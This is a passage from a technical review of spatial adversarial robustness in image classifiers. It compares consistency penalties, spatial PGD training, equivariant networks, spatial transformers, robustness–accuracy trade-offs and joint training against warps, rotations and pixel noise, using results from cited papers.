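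This test included three angles that the networks had never trained on. A penalty that makes predictions agree at 0 and 60 degrees doesn't directly constrain predictions at 30. Yang and colleagues drew their training transformations from the whole tested range, which probably explains much of the difference in gains. But this difference in training doesn't explain why the ranking of the two penalties changed, so there is little reason to prefer KL in general.

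Wang, Huang and colleagues also measured invariance directly. For each image, they found the nearest neighbours in the network's outputs and counted how many were rotated copies of that image rather than other images of the same class. On MNIST, augmentation alone and augmentation with a cosine-similarity penalty had almost the same worst-case accuracy, 93.6% and 93.5%, but their invariance scores were 58.3% and 29.1%. A network can therefore classify a digit correctly at every tested angle even though its outputs vary considerably. The theorem rules this out only for the perfect minimizer.

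The penalty may add nothing on an easier problem. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) tested penalties on MNIST digits rotated by random angles over the full circle. No penalty improved on augmentation alone when the training rotations also covered the full circle. With a narrower training range, the KL penalty and one based on squared differences helped, but several others reduced the network to chance accuracy when weighted heavily. The paper's explanation for the lack of improvement is that well-designed augmentation can already make a network invariant. That is plausible for digits under random rotations, but augmentation over the full tested range still left 42% of CIFAR-10 photographs misclassified under at least one transformation in a grid search.

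### Spatial PGD, a weak attack that trains well

Training with spatial PGD and a penalty produced the best CIFAR-10 networks (last row of the table). This is odd, because spatial PGD misses most of the errors that a grid search finds, and such a weak search should be of little use for training. The network trained without a penalty had an accuracy of 89.87% under spatial PGD and 69.74% under the grid search.

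The penalty turns out to matter a great deal here. The next table compares the two searches when everything else is the same.

| Penalty and images in the classification loss | Dataset | Worst-of-10 | Spatial PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, transformed images | CIFAR-10 | 71.17% | 69.74% |
| None, transformed images | SVHN | 90.35% | 87.29% |
| None, transformed images | CIFAR-100 | 38.21% | 37.87% |
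| Logit pairing, both | CIFAR-10 | 75.89% | 77.72% |
| Logit pairing, both | SVHN | 92.17% | 92.42% |
| Logit pairing, both | CIFAR-100 | 49.30% | 52.58% |
| KL, original images | CIFAR-10 | 77.34% | 78.89% |
| KL, original images | SVHN | 92.27% | 92.62% |

Without a penalty, spatial PGD does slightly worse than worst-of-10 on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on SVHN. With a penalty, it does better on both datasets, although its lead on SVHN is small. The two searches take similar amounts of computation.

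The training version of spatial PGD starts at a random point and takes five steps, each 0.3 degrees in angle and 0.03 pixels in each shift. The search therefore moves the picture at most 1.5 degrees and 0.15 pixels in each direction from its random start, so the result is almost a random draw. Even so, these small steps toward higher loss seem to have added 11 points to the 58.29% that random augmentation reached without a penalty.

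Repetition is a partial explanation. An attack searches each picture for an error once, whereas training searches it about a hundred times, each time from a new starting point, so even a weak search eventually covers most of the range. But random augmentation uses just as many starting points and does much worse.

Another possibility is that the nudge flattens the loss. Training on the uphill side of each random transformation would favor a loss that changes slowly with the angle, which would leave less room for narrow patches of error. A flat loss would also explain why gradient attacks find so few errors in these networks, since the attacks would have no slope to follow. However, gradient attacks also work badly on standard networks, which are trained without the nudge.

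Variety in the training examples could also matter, but it does not seem to be enough on its own. Single random draws are as varied as spatial PGD's examples, yet with the same KL penalty they reached 73.50%, well below the 78.89% for spatial PGD. Worst-of-10 may keep returning to the same few hard transformations of a picture, while spatial PGD spreads its examples over the whole range, and a penalty on disagreement anywhere in that range might benefit from the spread.

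The software could also be the cause. Yang and colleagues used TensorFlow's image functions for most transformations but a separate, differentiable version for the gradient search. Slight differences in blurring or at the borders could change what the network learns. Yang and colleagues report the mismatch between attack and training but test none of these explanations. A simple first check would be to run spatial PGD with zero steps, which is a random draw through the same code. If grid accuracy fell back to about 58%, the gradient steps would be responsible for the difference. If it stayed near 70%, the software would be responsible.

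### A quarter turn and a ten-degree tilt

Penalties push a network towards invariance through its training data. An equivariant network instead has some of the symmetry in its structure. If g is a transformation of the image, the features F satisfy

F(g x) = g′ F(x)

where g′ is a known rearrangement of the features. An ordinary convolution does this for shifts. It applies the same filter at every position, so moving the picture moves the features by the same amount. A group-equivariant network extends this to quarter turns by applying each filter in four orientations, 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Turning the picture by 90 degrees then moves the features around and swaps the four orientations. Averaging over positions and orientations at the end makes the prediction invariant to quarter turns.

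Quarter turns work neatly because they move every pixel in a square grid exactly onto a grid point, and a 3 by 3 filter turned by 90 degrees is still a 3 by 3 filter. A ten-degree turn puts most pixels between grid points, and the network has no copy of its filters at that angle.

Because of the built-in symmetry, the network makes the same prediction for a picture tilted by 10, 100, 190 or 280 degrees, so if it misclassifies the picture at one of these angles, it does so at all four. But no two angles within the tested range of ±30 degrees are a quarter turn apart, so the symmetry does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same when a picture is rotated within that range, for example from zero to 10 degrees.

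Yang and colleagues tested a G-ResNet44, a 44-layer network equivariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. With standard training, its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.85%, compared with 9.52% for the ordinary ResNet-32. With random rotations added, it reached 71.64%, compared with 58.29% for the ordinary network. Sharing filters between orientations may help the network learn more from each rotated example, though its additional layers may also have contributed.

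Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *You can't have it all* that group-equivariant networks still need transformed training images to become robust to random rotations, but need fewer of them than ordinary networks do.

Yang and colleagues claim that their penalties outperform these handcrafted networks. On CIFAR-10 with a single random draw, the KL penalty beats the G-ResNet44 (71.60%) by about two points, but the squared distance only matches it. The lead is clearer on SVHN, where the ordinary network with a random draw and the KL penalty reached 90.69% and the G-ResNet44 with random rotations reached 84.9%. They leave training an equivariant network with a penalty to future work. That combination could well do better than either method alone.

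### Undoing the rotation

A spatial transformer handles transformations more directly. One part of the network estimates how the picture is positioned, a second warps it back and a third classifies the result. On SVHN, a spatial transformer trained as a single network with random rotations reached 79.28% grid accuracy, below the ordinary network's 82.60%.

Yang and colleagues therefore also trained the parts separately. One ResNet-32 learned to predict the angle and shifts applied to a picture, and a second, trained with random augmentation, classified the corrected picture. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83% to 84%, higher than that of any penalized network, but only with one correction method.

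Suppose the attacker rotates a picture by 30 degrees and the first network estimates 28. In the favourable version, the software rotates the original picture once, by the remaining 2 degrees, so the picture keeps nearly all its content and has almost no empty border. In the other version, the software rotates the attacker's picture back by 28 degrees. This doesn't recover the content that the first rotation pushed out of the frame, and it adds new empty areas and blurs the picture a second time. Grid accuracy then falls to between 43% and 45%.

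A deployed classifier receives only the turned picture, so the lower range is the realistic one. It is even below the 58.29% that random augmentation achieves without any correction. The pattern is the same on SVHN, with about 91% in the favourable version, 60% to 65% in the realistic one, and 82.60% for the classifier alone. The estimates of angle and shift are evidently good. Accuracy falls because the classifier never trained on pictures turned twice. Training it on them might recover much of the loss, but would not restore the missing corners.

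### Other architectures

An earlier comparison may have made equivariant networks look more robust than they are. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested three equivariant designs on rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They measured the average share of these transformations that changed a correct prediction, a measure closer to random accuracy than to grid accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the share was 88.4% for an ordinary ResNet-44 and 70.1% for its group-equivariant version. For rotations alone, it was 77.9% and 52.1%.

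These failure rates are suspiciously high. Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network got only 39% of randomly transformed pictures wrong, even with rotations up to three times as large. Dumont and colleagues found that their ordinary network almost never failed on birds, and concluded that it had learned nearly invariant features for that class. A simpler explanation is that it labelled most transformed pictures as birds. A network that labelled every picture a bird would fail on about 90% of the pictures and never on a bird. If something like this happened, perhaps because of a mismatch in how the pictures were prepared, the CIFAR-10 comparison is weak evidence about equivariance.

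The other results are more mixed. On MNIST, rotations and shifts together changed 6.2% of an ordinary network's correct predictions, 3.4% of the group-equivariant network's, and 20.5% of those of a Harmonic Network, whose filters are equivariant to rotations by any angle. Even against rotations alone, the Harmonic Network did worse than the ordinary one (4.8% against 1.2%), so equivariance to small angles, which the quarter-turn networks lack, was not enough to make a network robust to small rotations. On ImageNet, a network with rotating filters lowered the share of correct predictions changed from 6.8% to 5.7%, but did slightly worse against shifts.

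Later work has added little on worst-case rotations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still cites a single earlier study for the claim that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks combining rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant branches resist adversarial examples significantly better than ordinary ones, without adversarial training. That result concerns small, often imperceptible perturbations, and Dumont and colleagues had found that equivariance gave no significant benefit against these. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Yang and colleagues' comparison between penalties and equivariant networks under a grid search.

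For shifts, changing the architecture can help without any extra training images. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, from 2026, starts from VGG-16, an older ImageNet network whose final layers have separate weights for each position in the image. Averaging each feature over all positions removes the need for these separate weights. On 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average loss of accuracy relative to centred pictures fell from 0.09 to 0.05 in the best version. Because this is an average over shifts, the worst shift of each picture may reduce accuracy much more.

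The remaining sensitivity comes partly from pooling layers, which summarize small blocks of neighbouring values. If the blocks are two pixels wide, shifting the picture by two pixels keeps the same values grouped together, but shifting it by one pixel regroups them and changes the result. In a small MNIST experiment, accuracy rose and fell as the shift increased, with a period equal to the block width.

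Averaging doesn't help against rotation or scaling, and one version that averages features at several depths did worse than the original VGG-16 under rotation. The filters still respond to edges at particular angles, so a rotation changes the features before the network averages them.

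## Whether spatial robustness costs ordinary accuracy, 2019 to 2024

Training against pixel noise usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, called natural accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) measured a drop from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 when training against noise of up to 8/255. Training against rotations and shifts lowers natural accuracy far less and sometimes raises it. Yang and colleagues proved that it does not lower natural accuracy under certain assumptions, which real pictures and networks only partly meet.

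### Why the ideal classifier loses nothing

The proof shows that any classifier that minimizes the average worst-case loss also minimizes the ordinary loss if three assumptions hold. The first two, also used in the theorem on invariance, are that families of rotated and shifted pictures don't overlap and that the available classifiers include every invariant one. The third is that each label has the same probability for every member of a family. For example, a blurred house number may be a 1 in 80% of cases and a 7 in 20%, as long as its tilt doesn't change those probabilities.

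Write N(f) for the ordinary loss of a classifier f and W(f) for its worst-case loss. Start with a classifier that minimizes N. In each family, find the output with the lowest expected loss and give it to every member. Since the label odds are the same throughout the family, N doesn't rise. The new classifier, h, still minimizes N, and because its output never varies within a family, W(h) = N(h). For any classifier g that minimizes W,

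N(g) ≤ W(g) ≤ W(h) = N(h)

Suppose a classifier h has the lowest possible ordinary loss, and its loss on an image stays the same when the image is transformed. Its worst-case loss over the transformed versions then equals its ordinary loss. A classifier g that minimizes worst-case loss can't have a higher worst-case loss than h. Its ordinary loss can't exceed its worst-case loss either, because the original image is one of the versions considered. So g also reaches the lowest possible ordinary loss.

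The argument fails if the tilt carries information about the label. Suppose every mark is a 1 or a 7, and half are upright and half are tilted. 90% of the upright marks are 1s, and 60% of the tilted marks are 7s. A classifier that answers 1 for upright marks and 7 for tilted ones is wrong 25% of the time. A classifier that has to give the same answer for both does best with 1, and it is wrong 35% of the time.

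Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If every member of each family occurs in the data, and the loss meets a technical condition, then every classifier that minimizes the ordinary loss is invariant. Training a network towards invariance should then also improve its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Sets that overlap

Yang and colleagues argue that pixel noise is fundamentally different from spatial transformations, because the sets of allowed perturbations around different images overlap. With a limit of 8/255, 32 steps can turn any image into any other, so a classifier whose answer was constant within every set would give the same answer for all images. They point to earlier toy examples in which the classifier most robust to noise has a higher ordinary loss than the best classifier, even with unlimited data.

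For photographs, the difference seems smaller than this suggests. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people don't notice small pixel noise, so a person is already a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The inequalities above require only that some classifier h minimize the ordinary loss and give the same answer under every allowed change to a real picture. For pixel noise, such a classifier can exist if pictures of different classes lie far enough apart.

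Rotation sets can overlap too, depending on how large the allowed rotations are. A plus sign turned by 45 degrees is a multiplication sign. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, the two signs never look the same. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, their ranges overlap, so any classifier must mislabel at least one of the signs at some allowed angle.

### The assumptions on real pictures

Small rotations seem to preserve labels. Yang and colleagues point out that the digits in SVHN keep their labels when rotated by up to 30 degrees. If half turns were included, a 6 could become a 9, so an invariant classifier would have to give both the same label. It would get half of them wrong if 6s and 9s were equally common, even though an ordinary classifier can tell them apart.

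The theorem fits digital images less well because it assumes that the pixels sampled from a continuous picture determine that picture exactly. Yang and colleagues say in their appendix that this typically holds in practice, but when describing their experiments they write that the mapping is generally not one-to-one. Alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, are a simple counterexample, because a half-pixel shift turns them the same grey whichever colour comes first.

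Empty corners cause a larger problem because black wedges rarely occur in natural photographs. Engstrom and colleagues gained two points of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by switching from black to mirror filling. That gain is larger than the 1.7 points that Yang and colleagues' KL-penalized network lost on the same dataset, so the filling could explain much of the loss.

A real network also can't represent every invariant classifier. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) show how limited capacity can make augmentation harmful. Suppose all photographs of water birds have water in the background, all photographs of land birds have land, and the available classifiers can use only the background. Ordinary training quickly finds a rule that classifies every natural photograph correctly. Augmentation that swaps the backgrounds adds a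 copy of each bird against the other background, with the same label. No available classifier fits all these pictures, and a learner that can't tell originals from copies can no longer use the background to predict the label. A small network that can recognize upright cars but not tilted ones could face a milder version of this problem.

### Gains on SVHN, mixed results on CIFAR

The table gives natural accuracy for networks that Yang and colleagues trained, averaged over five runs.

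| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48% | 92.11% | 70.23% |
| Random augmentation | 93.97% | 89.93% | 66.62% |
| Worst-of-10, transformed images only | 96.03% | 91.76% | 68.79% |
| Worst-of-10, original and transformed images | 96.56% | 93.44% | 73.03% |
| Worst-of-10, squared-distance penalty | 96.53% | 90.53% | – |
| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 96.13% | 90.41% | – |

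On SVHN, a network trained with worst-of-10 and the squared-distance penalty made 23% fewer errors than the standard network. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with worst-of-10 and the KL penalty made about a fifth more errors than the standard one.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain on SVHN to the many angles at which house numbers already appear. Robust training then teaches the network to handle variation that also occurs in the ordinary test pictures, as the converse theorem suggests.

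This explanation is plausible, but it leaves some results unexplained. Random augmentation lowered accuracy on SVHN by 1.5 points, although it covered the same range of tilts. Adding the squared-distance penalty to a single random draw, with the classification loss on the original images, raised accuracy to 96.34%. Worst-of-10 training on both original and transformed images raised accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100, where varied orientation is not the proposed explanation.

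The mixed training probably helps natural accuracy because the network still sees upright images with complete borders, like those in the ordinary test. It also reduces robustness, lowering grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.17% to 68.14%. But a lack of original images can't explain the drop in natural accuracy with a penalty. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 with the KL penalty reached only 90.83% even when the classification loss used the original images alone, and the squared-distance penalty reached 88.32%. Natural accuracy fell as the weight of the penalty rose, so a weight smaller than the one tuned for grid accuracy should reduce it less.

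### When a correct example does harm

When data is limited, training on transformed copies can lower ordinary accuracy even if every copy has the right label and the model can represent the true function. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with linear regression. When there are fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data, and they use the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

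In a simple case with three features, the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₃, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit its training data. If the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 2, it picks (0, 0, 2). Adding a transformed copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 2, changes the weights to (1, 1, 2). The true weights are (2, 0, 2), so the copy halves the error in the weight of x₁ but also puts a weight on x₂, which should have none.

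The harm depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary data. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, the expected squared error is the sum, over all features, of the squared error in the feature's weight times the feature's variance. With variances of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, the error rises from 4 to 11.

In general, the error before adding copies minus the error after is

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

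Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, v is the part of the true weights that the copies newly determine, and w is the part that remains undetermined. In the example, v = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0), which gives 11 − 18 = −7. The error can't rise if all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the training examples and copies together determine every weight.

The same thing can happen when fitting a curve. If the true function is a staircase and there are only a few training points, a straight line stays close to most of it. Adding points just beside the training points forces the curve to be flat there, which can make a smooth curve miss badly in regions with little data.

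Raghunathan and colleagues tested neural networks with small pixel noise and found that the loss of natural accuracy shrank as they enlarged the training set from a fortieth of CIFAR-10 to all of it. They did not vary the amount of data for rotations, so these experiments don't establish that spatial training causes a similar loss.

### Adding unlabelled pictures

Raghunathan and colleagues tried to avoid losing ordinary accuracy by using robust self-training, a method from earlier work on pixel noise. They trained an ordinary network on the labelled images and used it to label a large unlabelled set. They then trained a new network on original and transformed images from both sets.

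In the regression example, unlabelled data would show that x₂ varies much more than x₁. The learner can then require equal predictions for the training example and its copy while staying as close as possible to the ordinary learner's predictions on typical data. This gives weights of about (1.82, 0.18, 2) and an error of 0.36, below both 4 and 11. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data and no label noise, self-training never has a higher ordinary error than the ordinary learner, and its worst-case error equals its ordinary error.

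They also tested the usual rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, with a 40-layer wide residual network and the 775-point grid. Self-training used 500,000 unlabelled images from the Tiny Images dataset.

| Training | Natural | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Random augmentation | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Random augmentation, self-training | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Worst-of-10, self-training | 95.8% | 75.1% |

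Spatial training did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy here, even without the unlabelled pictures. The gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points are small, since the standard error of an accuracy near 95% on 10,000 test images is about 0.2 points. The self-training objective gives original and transformed images equal weight. If the networks without unlabelled pictures also trained on both, these results agree with those Yang and colleagues got from mixed training. The network was also larger than theirs, which may have helped.

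Robust training had not lowered ordinary accuracy in this experiment, so the results can't show that unlabelled data reverses such a loss. The further gain of 0.7 to 0.8 points may come just from having eleven times as many training pictures. In the pixel-noise experiments, self-training without any robust loss raised ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%, but the rotation experiments had no such control.

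Unlabelled data reduced the loss of natural accuracy caused by training against pixel noise. With noise up to 8/255, it raised natural accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, recovering more than half of the loss. With noise up to 2/255, it more than made up for the loss. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the trade-off completely.

### How many labelled pictures invariance saves

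The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that the classifiers can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the set makes no errors, the number of training examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by ε.

Shao and colleagues adapt the VC dimension to transformations. Suppose a set of classifiers can give any labels to 1,000 upright pictures at each of 12 rotations. Its VC dimension on these images is 12,000. If all 12 versions of a picture must share a label, only 1,000 labels can be chosen independently, so the adapted measure is 1,000. When some available classifier is right on all originals and all transformed copies, the number of examples augmentation needs grows with the adapted measure, while a learner that doesn't know the transformations may need a number that grows with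 the ordinary VC dimension.

Augmentation can still need far more data than the optimal algorithm, because it uses the invariance of the training pictures only. The optimal algorithm also uses the copies of each test picture, and checks which labels the available classifiers could give to all of them at once. If no available classifier is right on all the copies, as with the birds, an optimal learner has to distinguish originals from copies. Worst-of-10 training with a separate loss term for the originals does this crudely.

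Most of these results assume that the transformations form a group, so that combining two of them gives another member of the set. Rotations limited to 30 degrees don't form a group, because two of them can add up to 60 degrees.

A later paper by Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, drops this assumption and analyses worst-case training directly. In their version, the attacker chooses one transformation for all pictures instead of a different one for each. Accuracy under this weaker attack lies between grid accuracy and random accuracy, which for Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network leaves a range from 2.8% to about 61%. The number of examples that suffices to come within ε of the best worst-case error, with probability 1 − δ, is of the order of

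(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension of the classifiers combined with the transformations. For rotations and shifts, d is no larger than for the classifiers alone if their first layer can apply any linear map to the pixels. Rotating an image with interpolation is itself a linear map, so rotation followed by such a layer is just another layer of the same kind. Montasser and colleagues count convolutional networks among the models this covers. But a convolution has to use the same filter at every position, and a rotation followed by a convolution generally doesn't have this form, so the result doesn't seem to apply to them directly.

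They also give a method for a finite set of transformations when no classifier fits them all. Each round trains a new classifier, then gives more weight to the transformations on which that classifier does badly. The method takes 8 ln|T| / ε² rounds, where |T| is the number of transformations. For the 775-point grid and an ε of 5 percentage points, that is about 21,000 rounds.

Montasser and colleagues also show that the worst-case objective itself can reduce natural accuracy. Suppose one classifier has an error of 1% under two transformations and 49% under a third, while another has 49% under all three. If no classifier can do better than 49% on the third, the two are equally good under the worst-case objective, even if one of the easy transformations leaves the picture unchanged. When one transformation is too severe, lower error on the others may therefore not improve the objective. Montasser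 and colleagues propose maximizing the number of transformations with low error instead, or measuring each error against the lowest one achievable under that transformation.

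## Training on warps, rotations and pixel noise together, from 2019

Training against rotations and shifts reduces natural accuracy only slightly, but it leaves a network vulnerable to pixel noise, and training against noise leaves it vulnerable to rotations. A network that has to withstand both therefore needs to train on both. Researchers who tried this from 2019 onwards found that training against noise and very small warps together works fairly well. But a network trained against both noise and large rotations does worse against each than a network trained against that one alone. Two groups also proved that this kind of conflict exists in simple statistical models, though their proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold for photographs.

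### Training on flow fields alone

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, trained networks on warps that move each pixel separately. The stAdv attack uses a smoothness penalty to keep such warps small. This penalty sets no fixed limit and requires a slow solver. Zhang and Wang instead limit the length of every displacement vector in the flow field to 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

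1. Start from a random flow field within the limit.
2. Warp the original image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel's displacement.
3. Rescale each pixel's gradient to length 1 and move its displacement by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Shorten any displacement longer than 0.3 pixels to 0.3.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop after the last step.

The search adds up the displacements and always applies the total to the original image, because warping an already warped image would blur it again. Training uses five steps of 0.1 pixels. Two displacements within the limit differ by at most 0.6 pixels, so five steps can cross most of the allowed range. The test attack uses 20 steps of 0.15 pixels.

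The table shows the accuracy of a wide 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The noise limit is 8/255, and the last column is for an attack that combines a warp with noise.

| Training | Natural | Noise | Warp | Warp and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Noise, seven steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warps, five steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
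| Both, five steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Noise, one step | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Warps, one step | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Both, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Five-step training on warps raised accuracy under warps from almost zero to 70.8% and lowered natural accuracy by 4.6 points. Warp training also gave some protection against noise, and noise training gave more protection against warps. Zhang and Wang conclude that the two attacks partly overlap, and they contrast this with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that noise and movement are largely independent.

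Both findings can be right because the movements differ so much in size. Under bilinear interpolation, a horizontal movement of 0.3 pixels changes a pixel's value by 0.3 times its difference from the neighbouring value. If neighbours differ by less than about 27 on the scale from 0 to 255, the change stays within the noise limit of 8. Over much of a photograph, such a warp is therefore a form of pixel noise, and it exceeds the limit only near edges. A rotation of about 0.8 degrees moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 pixels, whereas Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees.

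For the same reason, there is little reason to expect training on these warps to protect against large rotations, and Zhang and Wang did not test whether it does.

### Warps and noise in one attack

For joint training, Zhang and Wang build each training image as

x̄ = T(x, ω) + δ

where ω is the flow field and δ is the noise. The search updates them in turn. It computes the gradient for the current image and adjusts ω, then warps the image with the new ω, computes a second gradient and adjusts δ. With a single gradient for both, the noise would be fitted to edges that the warp is about to move.

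This alternating search worked much better than simpler ways of combining the two attacks. Among networks trained with one step, updating the warp and the noise from a single gradient gave 23.8% accuracy under the combined attack. Running a warp attack and a noise attack as separate modules gave 31.8%, and the alternating search gave 53.1%.

With five steps, joint training more than doubled accuracy under the combined attack compared with training on noise or warps alone. It lowered natural accuracy to 76.4%, and accuracy under warps was ten points lower than with warp training alone. Accuracy under noise rose from 44.9% to 50.4%, but the gain may not be due to the warps, because the jointly trained network also had three times as many passes through the data, softened training labels, and attacks aimed at a random wrong label.

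One-step training looks better in every column and takes three forward and backward passes per batch instead of eleven, but its results are harder to believe. The network trained on both was 64.0% accurate under 20 steps of noise search but only 52.7% accurate under 100 steps, so the shorter attack had missed many errors. The network trained with a single gradient for both had 91.8% natural accuracy and 95.5% accuracy under a one-step noise attack, although an attack should lower accuracy. One-step training seems to have caused some gradient masking, in which a network learns to give misleading gradients instead of becoming robust.

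Zhang and Wang ran one check for gradient masking. They attacked the one-step network with images made to fool a second network trained in the same way, and its accuracy was 82.4% under noise and 79.8% under the combined attack. These transferred attacks worked worse than direct ones. They should have worked better if the network's gradients were useless, so the masking is probably partial. Under the combined attack, one-step joint training reached 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 14.5% for one-step noise training, and 38.8% on SVHN, compared with 35.0%, but these gains need the same caution.

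### The worst attack or the average of both

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used large rotations and shifts, up to the usual limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels. For each training image, they used a gradient search to find adversarial noise, and tried 10 random combinations of rotation and shift to find the one with the highest loss. They then trained either on whichever of the two attacked images had the higher loss, or on both with their losses averaged. Both versions require computation proportional to the number of attack types.

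These versions match two ways of scoring a network. In the worst-attack score, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under noise and under movement, applied separately. The average score is the mean of accuracy under noise and accuracy under movement. The noise limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is twice as large.

| Training | MNIST, worst | MNIST, average | CIFAR-10, worst | CIFAR-10, average |
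|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Noise | 0.2% | 45.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Both, average loss | 82.9% | 87.3% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Both, higher loss | 83.8% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| Best possible without conflict | 91.4% | 93.0% | 71.0% | 76.8% |

Networks trained on one attack had almost no robustness to the other, while those trained on both were substantially robust to both. Training on the average of the two losses or on the higher one made no clear difference, since the standard error with 1,000 test images is more than a percentage point.

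The last row is for a hypothetical network that matches each specialist at its own task. On MNIST, the noise specialist reached 91.4% accuracy under noise, and the spatial specialist reached 94.6% under rotations and shifts. The network trained on the higher of the two losses reached 89.6% under noise, 1.8 points below the specialist, and 85.6% under rotations and shifts, 9.0 points below.

For the worst attack, the last row also assumes that the images that fail under one attack include all those that fail under the other. That assumption is optimistic even if training against both attacks creates no conflict. If the specialists' errors were independent, only 86.5% of MNIST images and about 59% of CIFAR-10 images would be classified correctly under both attacks. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 network does better, at 65.7%, because its errors under the two attacks fall largely on the same images.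 Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

### Half a rotation and half the noise

An attacker can combine noise and movement, so Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed attacks that split a single budget between the two. If a share β of the budget goes to movement, the attacker may rotate the image by up to 30β degrees, shift it by up to 3β pixels and add noise of up to (1 − β) times the usual limit. At β = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this allows rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 1.5 pixels and noise of up to 2/255.

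Mixing two kinds of pixel noise gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. If one kind can lower the correct class's score by 3 and the other by 2, using each at half strength lowers it by 2.5, which is less than the first kind achieves alone. The damage from a rotation doesn't shrink in proportion to its angle. Half the angle may do nearly as much damage as the full angle, so the attacker can add half-strength noise while losing little of the rotation's effect.

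Experiments supported this reasoning. Mixing noise and movement lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on the higher loss from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L∞ noise with L1 noise, which limits the sum of all the changes, lowered a similar CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A network can therefore withstand noise and rotation separately but fail against a moderate amount of both together. Training on a combined image, as Zhang and Wang did for small warps, targets this weakness more directly than training on the worse of two separate images.

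### Why no feature withstands both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple model, no classifier can do well against both noise and movement. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a picture consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²),  x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1),  with η = α/√d

N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. With α = 2 and d = 200, the strong feature averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign is nearly always right. Each weak feature averages only ±0.14 with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign is right 56% of the time. The sum of the 200 weak features still gives the right label about 98% of the time.

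The noise attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.28. This hardly affects the strong feature but flips the sign of every weak feature's average. The spatial attacker may move the strong feature to any of N positions by swapping it with the feature there. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. Swapping doesn't affect the weak features as a group, because they all have the same distribution.

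A classifier can rely on either kind of feature, and the table shows its error rate under each attack.

| Classifier | Noise | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the value in the strong feature's usual position | 8% | Nearly 100% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features that never move | 96% | 4% |

The first classifier fails when the attacker can move features, because the attacker can nearly always find one with the wrong sign among 48 weak features and move it to the strong feature's position.

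Combining both kinds of feature doesn't help either. In a picture with label +1, several weak features probably have values near −1, and the spatial attacker swaps one of them with the strong feature. The strong feature's usual position then holds a value near −1, the weak features together still indicate +1, and the moved strong feature doesn't stand out from the weak features around it. In a picture with label −1, the noise attacker reverses the weak features, so the usual position again holds −1 and the weak features again indicate +1. The two attacked pictures look nearly alike but have opposite labels, so any answer is wrong for one of them.

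The theorem states this as a lower bound. For every classifier, the average of the error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

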